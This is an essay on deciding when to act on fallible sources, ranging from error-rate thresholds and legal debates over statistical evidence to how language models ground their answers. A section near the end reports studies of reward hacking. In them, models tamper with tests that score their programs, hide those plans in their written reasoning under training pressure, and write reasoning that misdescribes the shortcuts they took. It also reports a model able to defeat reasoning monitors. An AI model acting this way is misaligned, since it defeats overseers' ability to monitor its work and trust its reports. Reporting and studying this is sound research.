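A check is worth more when many people share the answer it tests. With B = 1 and H = 19, a perfect check is worth at most 0.57 to one person with a 3% chance of error. If the same check settles the question for all thousand people, it is worth up to 570. A company that gives the same drug advice to every customer can therefore justify a review that would be far too expensive for any one of them.

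Individual users have little reason to consider any of this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, using real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms each chose a quarter at random, 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

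Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case careful human recruiters would have agreed about them too. Kim and colleagues also mention an argument that shared rankings can help applicants on average, because applicants with several offers can choose among them. But applicants whom the models misjudge can't escape the mistake by applying elsewhere.

### Acting without a known rate

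Often nobody knows the error rate. An error-rate requirement that forbade acting in such cases would be impossible to follow, because not acting also has consequences. As James pointed out, some choices are forced. A doctor with a feverish traveller and no laboratory must rely on either "this is malaria" or "this can wait". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness, whom doctors can either monitor or treat aggressively. Monitoring avoids side effects but may let the illness develop, so neither choice is a safe default.

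Manski compares several ways to make a decision when the evidence leaves a range of possibilities open. Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to let patients act on a model's replies to minor questions. B is 1 and H is 19, so the limit is 5%, and the staff know only that the error rate is between 0% and 8%. Letting a patient act is worth 1 if the rate is 0%, and 1 − 0.08 × 20 = −0.6 if it is 8%.

Bayesians would average the possible error rates, as the receptionist did when she was unsure of hers. If the staff think every rate from 0% to 8% is equally likely, the average is 4%, which is below the limit, so they should let patients act. Only the average matters for a single decision, because the expected harm rises in proportion to the error rate.

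Karnofsky, in *Bayesian Mindset*, defends acting on numerical estimates even when they come mostly from intuition. To estimate how likely a claim is, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and asks what he would pay for it and what he would sell it for. He would not pay $80 for a ticket on self-driving cars being on general sale by 2030, or sell one for $20, so he starts from about 50%. In another example, he estimates that visiting two friends during the COVID-19 pandemic carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of infection, and that an infection is as bad as losing about 80 days of life. The risk from the visit is then as bad as losing about an hour of life, which he can weigh against the pleasure of going.

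These estimates are most useful when they are far from the limit for acting. Karnofsky warns about "modesty probabilities", where people give an unlikely event a 1% or 10% chance only because they don't trust themselves with a lower number. If the patient's limit is 0.5% and her "1%" only means "almost certainly not", she can't tell which side of the limit she is on. Manski more generally criticizes what he calls "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) adds that statisticians disagree about which default probabilities people should use when they have no credible ones of their own, and that the choice can change the decision.

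A cautious clinic would use the highest plausible error rate, a rule known as maximin. At 8%, acting is worth −0.6 and not acting is worth 0, so the clinic should forbid acting. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ignores how much patients lose from not acting if the true rate is 0%. The result also depends on who decides which rates are plausible. A colleague who insists that 30% can't be ruled out can settle the matter without any new evidence. Maximin can also favour acting. For the traveller with a fever, the worst outcome of waiting is death, so a cautious doctor would treat.

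**Limiting regret.** In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. The shortfall is the option's regret. If the clinic lets patients act and the rate is 8%, it does 0.6 per patient worse than if it had forbidden acting. If it forbids acting and the rate is 0%, it does 1 per patient worse than if it had let them act. Letting patients act therefore has the smaller maximum regret. In a simple choice like this, limiting regret amounts to comparing the middle of the plausible range with the usual limit. The Bayesian average gives the same answer here, but it would not if the staff thought the higher rates were more likely.

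The clinic can reduce its maximum regret further by treating patients differently. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when either of two options might be better, a mixture of the two always has the smallest maximum regret. Here the clinic should pick 62.5% of patients at random and let them act, which makes its maximum regret 0.375 per patient, whichever end of the range is correct. Choosing at random would be a strange way for one patient to decide about one pill, but it lets a clinic with a thousand patients compare outcomes in the two groups.

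*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains that regret depends on the chance of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the resulting loss, and treats mistakes in either direction alike. Medical trials often treat them differently. Under the usual procedure, as Manski describes it, doctors should keep the existing treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. This favors the existing treatment regardless of how much patients stand to gain or lose.

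### Finding out by small trials

When a decision will come up many times, measuring the error rate is usually better than arguing about which rule to use. Suppose a pharmacy thinks a source is equally likely to be wrong 1% or 30% of the time. The average error rate is 15.5%, so with B = 1 and H = 19 the staff shouldn't rely on the source. But they could first ask it 20 questions whose answers they can look up, at a cost of 0.5 each.

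A source with a 1% error rate gets all 20 questions right about 82% of the time, and a source with a 30% error rate does so less than 0.1% of the time. If this source makes no mistakes, the staff can be almost sure that its error rate is 1%. With 1,000 later questions to answer, being able to rely on it after a perfect score adds about 325 on average, while running the trial subtracts 10. The Bayesian answer of "don't act" was correct only for a pharmacy that couldn't run the trial.

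Small trials work best when mistakes are harmless or easy to reverse. A gardener can spray one leaf before spraying the whole bed, and a company can have staff read a model's first 200 letters before sending any. The trial cases must also resemble the later ones, which they won't if the company tests the model on only the easiest letters.

People who keep using a source should continue to check it. Kiyani and colleagues designed a procedure that does not require known error rates. It accepts most high-scoring answers and rejects most low-scoring ones, but sends a small random selection of both for full inspection and adjusts the cut-offs according to the results. Without the random checks, users would inspect only the answers that looked doubtful and would never find out how many of the convincing ones were wrong. The procedure accepts less than a chosen share of the wrong answers, whatever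 questions people ask, apart from a margin that matters mainly at the start. This is not the same as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If half of all answers are wrong and the procedure accepts 10% of those along with every right one, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong.

The patient can't test the combination on herself in this way, because the first trial might cause a bad reaction. She could test the model on pairs of medicines listed in a reference book, but she would need about 600 pairs to establish a 0.5% limit on its error rate, and looking up her own pair would be quicker. If it is midnight and she can't reach anyone, she has no good estimate of the risk of taking the pill, but she knows how bad a night without it is because she has already had several.

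## Whether statistics alone can license action

The limit B/(B + H) does not depend on where an error rate comes from, but many philosophers and lawyers think the source matters. They hold that a claim supported only by a statistic can be almost certain without a person being entitled to simply believe it, or a court to act on it.

The standard example is a lottery ticket. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases. In the first, you hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. In the second, your ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and you have read in the newspaper that other numbers won. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you won is again one in a million. Most people say you know you have lost in the second case but not in the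 first.

There is also a logical reason not to believe outright that a ticket will lose. The evidence is equally good for every ticket, so if one such belief is reasonable, they all are. You could then reasonably believe that each ticket will lose and also that one of them will win. According to Shearer's *An Unfortunate Outcome of Banning Statistical Support for Belief*, the philosopher Dana Nelkin avoids this contradiction by holding that purely statistical evidence never makes a belief rational. On her view, you may believe only that your ticket will probably lose. Other philosophers accept all the beliefs about single tickets but deny that someone who believes each of several claims must also believe that all of them are true together.

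### Buses and gatecrashers

In 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver to swerve into a parked car, and didn't stop. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company that ran a bus line on that street. Because it was a civil case, she only had to show that her claim was more likely true than false, and most of the buses there belonged to the company. She lost both the case and the appeal. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, quotes a judge as saying that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim, but that this was not enough.

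The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson simplified the problem by imagining a town where six out of ten cabs are red. Later writers went back to buses, and in the usual version nobody can identify the bus, but the Blue Bus Company owns 70%, 80% or 90% of the buses in the area. Most people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that evidence, but could do so on the word of an eyewitness who is right only about 70% of the time. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak gives the company 80% of the buses and makes the witness in a parallel case 75% reliable, so a court would accept the weaker evidence.

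The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the gatecrasher case. In the version that Enoch and colleagues use, a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. John is in the crowd, and nobody knows anything else about him. It is 99% likely that he didn't pay, but few people would convict him. The same reasoning would justify convicting everyone in the stadium, including the ten who paid.

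### Thomson's causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people find the evidence in such cases lacking because it has no causal link to the fact. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked red to him. If Red Cab's drivers got drunk at a company party that evening, the party would explain why one of them caused the accident. The number of red cabs in town explains neither the witness's impression nor the accident. Thomson says causally linked evidence guarantees the conclusion, so a jury that relies on it isn't right merely by luck.

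Statistics can have such a link too. Suppose the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so Thomson accepts the figures as evidence in that applicant's case.

Smith objects that there is no causal link if a witness is lying or hallucinating, yet a court with no reason to doubt her may still rely on what she says. Thomson can answer that she doesn't require the link to exist. In a civil case, she requires the jury to think it more likely than not that it has a guarantee. Jurors who have heard a plausible witness can think so, but jurors who have heard only about market shares know that they have no guarantee. It is harder to explain why this should matter to a defendant, since a company that pays for an accident it didn't cause is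 no better off because the jury thought there was a causal link.

### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues use a different test, which is whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would probably not have held it had it been false. In these cases, beliefs based on statistics alone fail the test. If the bus had not been blue, the Blue Bus Company would still have owned most of the buses, though the witness would probably not have said that it was blue. If your ticket had won, the odds would have been the same, though the newspaper would probably have printed its number. And if John had been one of the ten who paid, a court relying on the other figures would still have convicted him.

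Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. Suppose you could choose the criminal courts your children will live under. One system convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. In their view, choosing the first would be a fetish about knowledge. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, also argues that epistemic reasons unrelated to accuracy don't easily show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility.

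Enoch and colleagues distrust market shares and crowd figures because verdicts based on them give people bad incentives. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on the percentage of gatecrashers, they will convict him whether he pays or not, so he might as well not pay. Similarly, if courts blamed the largest company for every unidentified bus, a smaller company would never pay for such accidents, however carelessly its drivers drove. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. For example, John could keep his ticket as proof that he paid.

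Smith gives two counterexamples to the sensitivity test. The first is a witness who correctly reports a blue bus but has a grudge against the bus company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her testimony isn't sensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge is still entitled to rely on it. In the second, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one has paid. The police catch Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. Suppose he stole it on impulse and wouldn't have been carrying one otherwise. The evidence against him is then sensitive, but the court still shouldn't convict him on it. If Joe is the one who paid, the evidence isn't sensitive, so the court would have to decide whether he is guilty before it could apply the test.

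These are good objections to sensitivity as a standard of proof. They weaken the argument from incentives less, because it concerns the court's policy rather than what happened to be true of Joe. If a court convicts everyone who leaves with a television, people have a reason not to take one, but someone who wants one has no reason to pay for it.

### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith proposes asking what would need explaining if the verdict turned out to be wrong. If a witness reported a blue bus and the bus was red, her mistake would need an explanation. Perhaps she lied or hallucinated, or the red company had put a false logo on its bus. If the court had relied on the blue company's 90% market share, there would be nothing to explain, because the bus was simply one of the other 10%. Smith says evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim's being false would require more explanation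 than its being true. He thinks a court should find against someone only if the evidence gives this kind of support, though the court may also require a high probability.

This test gives the expected results for the lottery, the bus and the gatecrashers, and it handles Smith's own counterexamples. The testimony of the witness with a grudge passes, because an error in it would need explaining. The evidence that Joe stole the television fails whether or not he did, so the court can apply the test without first deciding whether he is guilty.

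DNA evidence is a harder case. Suppose the police compare a sample from a crime scene with a database and find a match with a man who has no other known connection to the crime. An expert says that it is extremely unlikely that two people in the population share this profile. If two people did share it, that would be a coincidence and need no special explanation, so Smith's standard would rule out a conviction on the match alone. The sensitivity test would allow one, because if the man had not committed the crime, the police would probably not have found his DNA there. Some courts have convicted people on little more than a DNA match.

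Smith leaves open whether this case counts against the convictions or against his standard. It seems to count against the standard, at least as a way of protecting innocent people. If the chance of a coincidence is one in a million, an innocent man has much more to fear from an eyewitness who is wrong one time in twenty. Smith also admits he has not explained why the law should care about normic support, whereas Enoch and colleagues do explain why it should care about incentives.

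### Belief, credence and blame

Buchak thinks these cases reveal a difference between belief and credence. Suppose you leave a seminar room and come back to find your phone stolen. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should then be 10/11, or about 91%, and if you had to bet on one of them, you should bet on him. But Buchak says you shouldn't believe he did it, and he could fairly complain if you accused him. If men and women were equally likely to steal, and a witness who is right 90% of the time said he took the phone, you could believe it, although your credence would be slightly lower.

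On this view, evidence that raises a belief's probability can also be a reason to give it up. Kelly is on a game show and believes she won't win the prize, because she thinks another contestant, who hates her, chooses the winner. Her credence that she won't win is 0.95. Then she learns that the show picks the winner by a fair draw among 100 tickets. Her credence rises to 0.99, but now she should believe only that she almost certainly won't win.

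Buchak argues that betting depends on credence and blame on belief. A bettor weighs every possible outcome by its probability, but someone deciding whether to blame a person first settles whether he did it, and then blames him according to how bad it was. If you believe, with 99% confidence, that someone stole a chocolate bar, you feel mildly indignant. If you are 20% sure that he stole from a hungry orphan, you withhold your indignation rather than feel a fifth of what such a theft deserves. Enoch and Spectre similarly argue in *Statistical resentment* that knowing that 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other never makes it appropriate to resent one of them, though a reliable friend's report could.

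A defender of credence could say that condemning someone on statistics alone is so bad an outcome that the benefits hardly ever outweigh it. Buchak replies that people consider it forbidden, even if 99.9% of the person's group steal. She concedes that the defender's view would revise ordinary judgements only a little. On either view, a high probability of guilt isn't enough for blame.

### The knowledge norm of action

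Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, require more than probability for action in general. They argue that you should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it. If your best choice depends on whether the claim is true, they say, knowing it is also enough to make it an appropriate reason.

In one of Hawthorne and Stanley's examples, you own a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that you will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that you should therefore take the cent. This reasoning is absurd, and Hawthorne and Stanley's explanation is that you don't know you will lose. Another explanation, from decision theory, is that the ticket is worth 50 cents on average.

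Insurance looks like a counterexample. A couple who insure their house against fire don't know that there will be a fire, and would be astonished by one, but they are right to buy the policy. Schwarz thinks such situations occur all the time, because people often don't know which option is best and reasonably choose one with a good chance of success and little downside. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, also argues that people may treat something as a reason without knowing that it is true.

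Hawthorne and Stanley can answer the insurance case, because their principle restricts the reasons people may act on, not what they may do. If someone offers $5 for a lottery ticket worth $2 on average, you should sell it, but your reason should not be that it will lose. A surgeon may be right to perform a dangerous operation, but the reason cannot be that the patient will not die. In such cases, they allow the reason to be a probability, provided the person knows it. The couple's reason is then that there is, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire.

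With this amendment, the knowledge norm comes close to the error-rate requirement. The patient with two medicines may reason, "There is a 1% chance that the combination is unsafe, and that is low enough," but not, "The combination is safe, so I'll take it." The norm is stricter than the error-rate requirement if she has to know the exact figure, since a track record usually shows only that the error rate is below some limit.

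Letting people reason from what they know could also justify ignoring opposing evidence. Roger White raised this objection to conservatism. A patient who knows that the combination is safe could decide not to phone the pharmacist, because any evidence against it would be misleading. In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) reports that the best existing replies base such decisions on probabilities instead of knowledge. He considers this an overreaction and argues that a more careful principle about how knowledge guides decisions avoids the problem.

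### What a ban on statistics would cost

Shearer, developing a suggestion by David Christensen, argues that if statistics can't support beliefs, people must give up a great many ordinary ones. For example, Mary tells you that she is driving to New York for the weekend, and on Saturday you believe that she is there. She can't be there if a truck hit her on the way, and your only reason for thinking that none did is that such accidents are rare. If statistics can't support a belief, you aren't entitled to believe that she avoided an accident, or therefore that she is in New York. You also aren't entitled to believe that your fridge is still working, because a power surge might have broken it.

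One reply is that your belief rests on what Mary told you, and that you never thought about trucks. But "She told me she would be there" is a poor answer to someone who asks about trucks. It would also be odd if thinking about accidents made the belief irrational, because two people could then have the same evidence about Mary, and only the one who hadn't thought about accidents could rationally believe that she had arrived.

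This is a strong objection to Nelkin's ban, but it doesn't affect Buchak, who claims only that statistics sometimes fail to support belief. The ban would also restrict belief much more than action. Someone with a credence of 0.999 that Mary is in New York can still send flowers to her hotel.

Courts couldn't work without statistics, since jurors trust witnesses partly because people rarely hallucinate. Thomson accepts that a jury's confidence in a causal link may ultimately rest on statistics of this kind. The bus company's complaint is therefore that the evidence against it would be the same whichever bus was there, not that the evidence involves a statistic.

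### A source that is wrong 1% of the time

Suppose the patient's source is wrong 1% of the time when it answers "safe". Two very different sources could have that error rate. One answers "safe" to every question, and 99% of the combinations people ask it about are safe. The other compares the two medicines and gets 1% of safe combinations and 1% of dangerous ones wrong, and half the combinations people ask it about are dangerous. The table shows the results if each source answers 10,000 questions.

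| | Always answers "safe" | Compares the medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous combinations | 100 | 5,000 |
| "Safe" answers | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| "Safe" answers that are wrong | 100 (1%) | 50 (1%) |
| Dangerous combinations it calls safe | 100 of 100 | 50 of 5,000 |

If the combination had been dangerous, the first source would still have called it safe, while the second would almost certainly have given a warning, so only the second is sensitive. But if the patient knows nothing more and can't check, she should treat the two answers alike, because she would become ill equally often whichever source she relied on. With either answer, she can take the pill if her limit is 5% but not if it is 0.5%.

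The difference matters if she is an unusual patient. Suppose she has a kidney disease, and 20% of such combinations are dangerous for people who have it. The first source can't warn her of danger, so its "safe" is wrong 20% of the time. If the second source takes her disease into account and keeps its two 1% error rates, its "safe" is wrong in only 0.002/(0.002 + 0.792) ≈ 0.25% of cases. A sensitive source therefore gives her some protection if she has chosen the wrong reference class.

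An ordinary test may not show which kind of source she has. Three hundred random questions from the first group would include only about three dangerous combinations, so a source that always answered "safe" would get about 99% right. A better test would ask about combinations that a reference book lists as dangerous. A language model could also behave like the second source on common drugs and like the first on rare ones, so the test should use drugs like hers.

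The patient faces a further problem if she tells her husband that the pills are safe. Thomson illustrates it with a lottery in which Bert holds five of the 100 tickets. Alfred knows this and tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose", and that he may as well throw the tickets away. Thomson says that Bert can complain about this advice even if he does lose, because by saying "I know", Alfred invites him to rely on more than the odds, which Bert already knew. The patient may accept a 1% risk for herself, but she should tell her husband about the risk and let him decide whether to accept it.

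Using statistics about other people isn't always objectionable. Buchak compares a doctor, who may choose a drug because a condition is common in the patient's group, with a police officer who stops drivers because impaired driving is common in their group. Both may expect good results, but only the officer's action implies a judgement about someone's conduct.

Suppose tablets go missing from a pharmacy, and a source with a 1% error rate names the night assistant as the thief. The manager can reasonably lock the cabinet and count the stock every evening. Before he dismisses her, he should find out whether the source would have named her if she were innocent. If it named her only because night assistants commit 99% of such thefts, it would have named her whether or not she took the tablets, and even a 0.1% error rate wouldn't change that. If it named her because someone used her password to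 alter the stock records, the manager has evidence that may depend on what she did, and she can challenge it by showing that a colleague knew the password.

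## What grounds a language model's answer has

How a source arrives at its answers determines whether it would have answered differently if the facts had been different. If the accusation against the night assistant came from the pharmacy's stock records, the manager can look at those records. The patient's language model answered "yes" without searching the web. That answer also has a ground, but neither she nor the company that built the model can point to the pages it came from.

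### How an answer loses its sources

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them to predict how a text continues.

1. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens.
2. The model takes a passage and gives every possible next token a probability.
3. Software compares this with the token that really came next. It works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the prediction.
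4. It moves the parameters a tiny step in the better direction, then goes on to the next passage.
5. In further rounds of training, developers adjust the parameters to favour answers that people or automatic tests score highly.
6. When someone asks a question, the parameters no longer change. The model gives each possible first token a probability, the software picks one, and the model continues from there.

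*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes backpropagation, the method behind steps 3 and 4. Backpropagation starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the model's layers.

The sources disappear in step 4. Suppose a parameter starts at 0. A drug leaflet raises it by 0.03, a forum post lowers it by 0.01 and a recipe raises it by 0.02. Training keeps only the total, 0.04, which countless other texts could also have produced. A real model has billions of parameters. Each passage adjusts a great many of them, and the model keeps no record of which passage made which change. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, use the term "parametric knowledge" for information that a model stores in this way and that people can retrieve by asking questions.

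A developer could keep a log of every step, but could not use it to identify the source of an answer. To find out whether a leaflet made a difference, the developer would have to train the model again without it and compare the answers. Retraining for each leaflet is far too expensive, so researchers rely on approximations. Retraining might also fail to identify any single page as the source. If 500 pages say that the combination is safe, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer, although removing all 500 might.

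A model's parameters never recorded where it learned that India has more inhabitants than the United States, whereas a person who has forgotten her source may once have known it. If the patient asks for a reference, a model without search can write an author, a title and a year, because references often follow claims like this one. Reynolds (2026) says in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that genre shaped such a citation and that the model did not check it against records. The citation may still be correct, but the way the model produced it gives little reason to expect that.

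### Answers written from retrieved documents

Many services search the web or a private collection for relevant passages before answering, and give these to the model along with the question. The parameters still determine what the model writes, but there is now a record of the documents it was given.

If the patient gets an answer with a link to a leaflet, she can open the link to check that the page exists and supports the claim, but she can't see whether the answer depended on the leaflet. To find out, a tester could change "safe" to "unsafe" in the stored leaflet and ask again. If the answer were still "safe", the model must have been relying on something else, perhaps its parameters.

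The patient has little reason to care about this experiment. If the leaflet is accurate and lists the combination as safe, she has as much reason to believe the combination is safe as if she had found the leaflet herself, even if the model would have answered "yes" without the leaflet. The experiment matters more to a hospital that updates its leaflets every month and needs the model's answers to change with them.

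Reports on how well citations support answers can be hard to compare, because one may count supported claims and another may count fully supported answers. Suppose each answer makes eight claims, each with its own link, and 90% of the links support their claims. If the failures are independent, only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of answers are fully supported. It would then be accurate to report either that 90% of claims are supported or that most answers contain an unsupported claim. Neither figure measures how important the unsupported claims are, such as whether they concern a medicine's dose or the colour of its tablets.

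### Matching an answer to training text

Some tools search the training text for strings of words that appear in a finished answer. Outsiders can use these tools only if the developer has published that text.

A match proves that the words were in the training text. It is stronger evidence of copying if the string is long and unusual. Thousands of pages contain "take with a full glass of water", so a match on that phrase is weak evidence of copying. If an answer shares thirty unusual words with a page, coincidence is unlikely, but forty other sites may carry the same passage, and the tool can't show which copies influenced the answer.

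A match also doesn't show that the page supports the answer. For example, a page that says "It is a myth that you can take these two medicines together" contains the exact words "you can take these two medicines together". The lack of a match doesn't show that the model made something up either, because it may have paraphrased a leaflet. These tools are useful to a publisher who suspects copying. The patient could use one to find pages worth reading, but she would still have to read them to check whether they support the answer.

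### Whether a stated explanation is the real one

If the patient asks the model why the combination is safe, the explanation comes after the answer, so the words of the explanation can't have produced the answer. The same computations may contribute to both. But the model is now continuing a text that already says "yes", and if the software had happened to pick "no", the model might have defended "no" just as fluently. The shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings also gave reasons that weren't the real ones. Whatever produced the explanation, the patient can check whether it is right about the medicines, just as someone could check what the shoppers said about the knit.

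Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model continues from it, but it may leave out other things that affected the answer. Researchers have studied these omissions in cases of reward hacking, where a model learns to take shortcuts during training. For example, a model writing a computer program may get a high score by interfering with the automatic test that scores the program instead of solving the problem. Researchers can look for signs of the shortcut in the program and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

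OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often openly stated plans to misbehave in their written reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag these plans by reading it. When OpenAI penalised these statements in training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models no longer revealed their intentions. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong training pressure on written reasoning.

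Google has since published figures on the same effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's approach to safety for the model. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small run that did not contribute to any released model.

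| | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. Shortcuts were becoming more common, but anyone monitoring only the vocabulary would have thought they were becoming much rarer. With 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the same 26% growth, the number left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459.

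At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so it was worth reading. But when it mentioned no shortcut, that was weaker evidence than before that the solution didn't use one. Suppose 20% of solutions use a shortcut and the reasoning never mentions one that isn't there. A solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut then has a 2.7% chance of using one at the start of the run and an 8.3% chance at the end.

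Written reasoning can also mislead even when training does not penalise its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models in which training included a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. With this penalty, the model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described really solving the problem. Such reasoning is worse for a reader than none, because it gives her a false account of what the model did.

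Google now avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In thezvi's summary, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. One plausible explanation is that a model needs to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it. If so, written reasoning is a better guide to how a model solved a long problem than to why it answered "yes" to a short question. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was very good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it came out because no test for it existed yet.

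### Where an answer came from and whether anyone can check it

An answer can be easy to check even when its origin can't be traced. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that hundreds of research papers relied on. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on their blog *Computational Complexity*.

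The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. According to Aaronson (2026), the new method takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. For any fixed δ, n/√log n falls below δn once n is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

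The proof has a version in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that OpenAI decided to release both the ordinary proof and the Lean version. Lean applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, so anyone who judged the answer by how well it fitted the literature would have rejected it.

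People still need to know exactly what the program has checked. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than OpenAI's paper does, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* on Root.cz. The weaker limit is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, but anyone relying on the stronger one needs the paper's proof. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people take it to mean, though that is much less work than checking the whole proof. In an article about another OpenAI proof, Scientific American says that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

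Machine-checked proofs are an awkward case for the argument requirement. A biologist who believes that the hypothesis is false, on the grounds that Lean accepted the proof, may be unable to state a single step of it. A supporting argument exists, but she doesn't have it. She has higher-order evidence instead, because she knows that Lean very rarely accepts a bad proof. It would be absurd to tell her to drop the belief until she has learned complexity theory.

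Where an answer came from can matter a lot for other purposes. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This didn't make the solutions any less correct, but it changed who deserved credit for them and what they showed about the model.

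For someone who only wants to know whether an answer is true, its source determines how confident to be before checking it. How much the source still matters after the check depends on the check. The table below compares a source that is right half the time with one that is right 90% of the time, using two different checks. The first is a second opinion that endorses 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The second is a strict check that passes 95% of right answers and one in every million wrong answers.

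| | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 90% |
| A second opinion agrees | 76% | 97% |
| The answer passes the strict check | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Nobody can prove in Lean that two medicines are safe together, but having a pharmacist check an interaction database comes much closer to that kind of proof than getting a second opinion does. When there is no good way to check a claim, such as one about what two people said in private, whether to believe it depends almost entirely on how reliable the source is.

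### Reliability without transparency

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) asks when scientists are justified in believing the output of a program whose workings they can't follow. The usual answer is that someone must show how the program got from its data to its output. In one of Durán's examples, a system called BenevolentAI suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. A diagram of the data showed that the drug acts on proteins involved in the virus's entry into cells. Such a diagram helps explain the output and gives a biological reason that a doctor can check without the program.

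Durán thinks such explanations aren't necessary. On his view, which he calls computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable program produced it. A program is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs most of the time. The view applies Goldman's theory to computers, but it adds an account of how people can recognise reliability, by looking for three types of indicator:

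- the program's technical performance, such as its results on tests
- the scientific practice around it, including the methods and skills of the people who build and use it
- its standing among researchers who are in a position to accept or reject its results

Durán compares this to a microscope. People trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, trained researchers operate it, and a community of experts can dispute what those researchers report.

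Durán argues by example that good test results alone are not enough to justify a belief. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on about 1,850 identity photographs. Of these, 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The program told the two groups apart with about 95% accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just been fitting noise. Durán holds that this still doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face.

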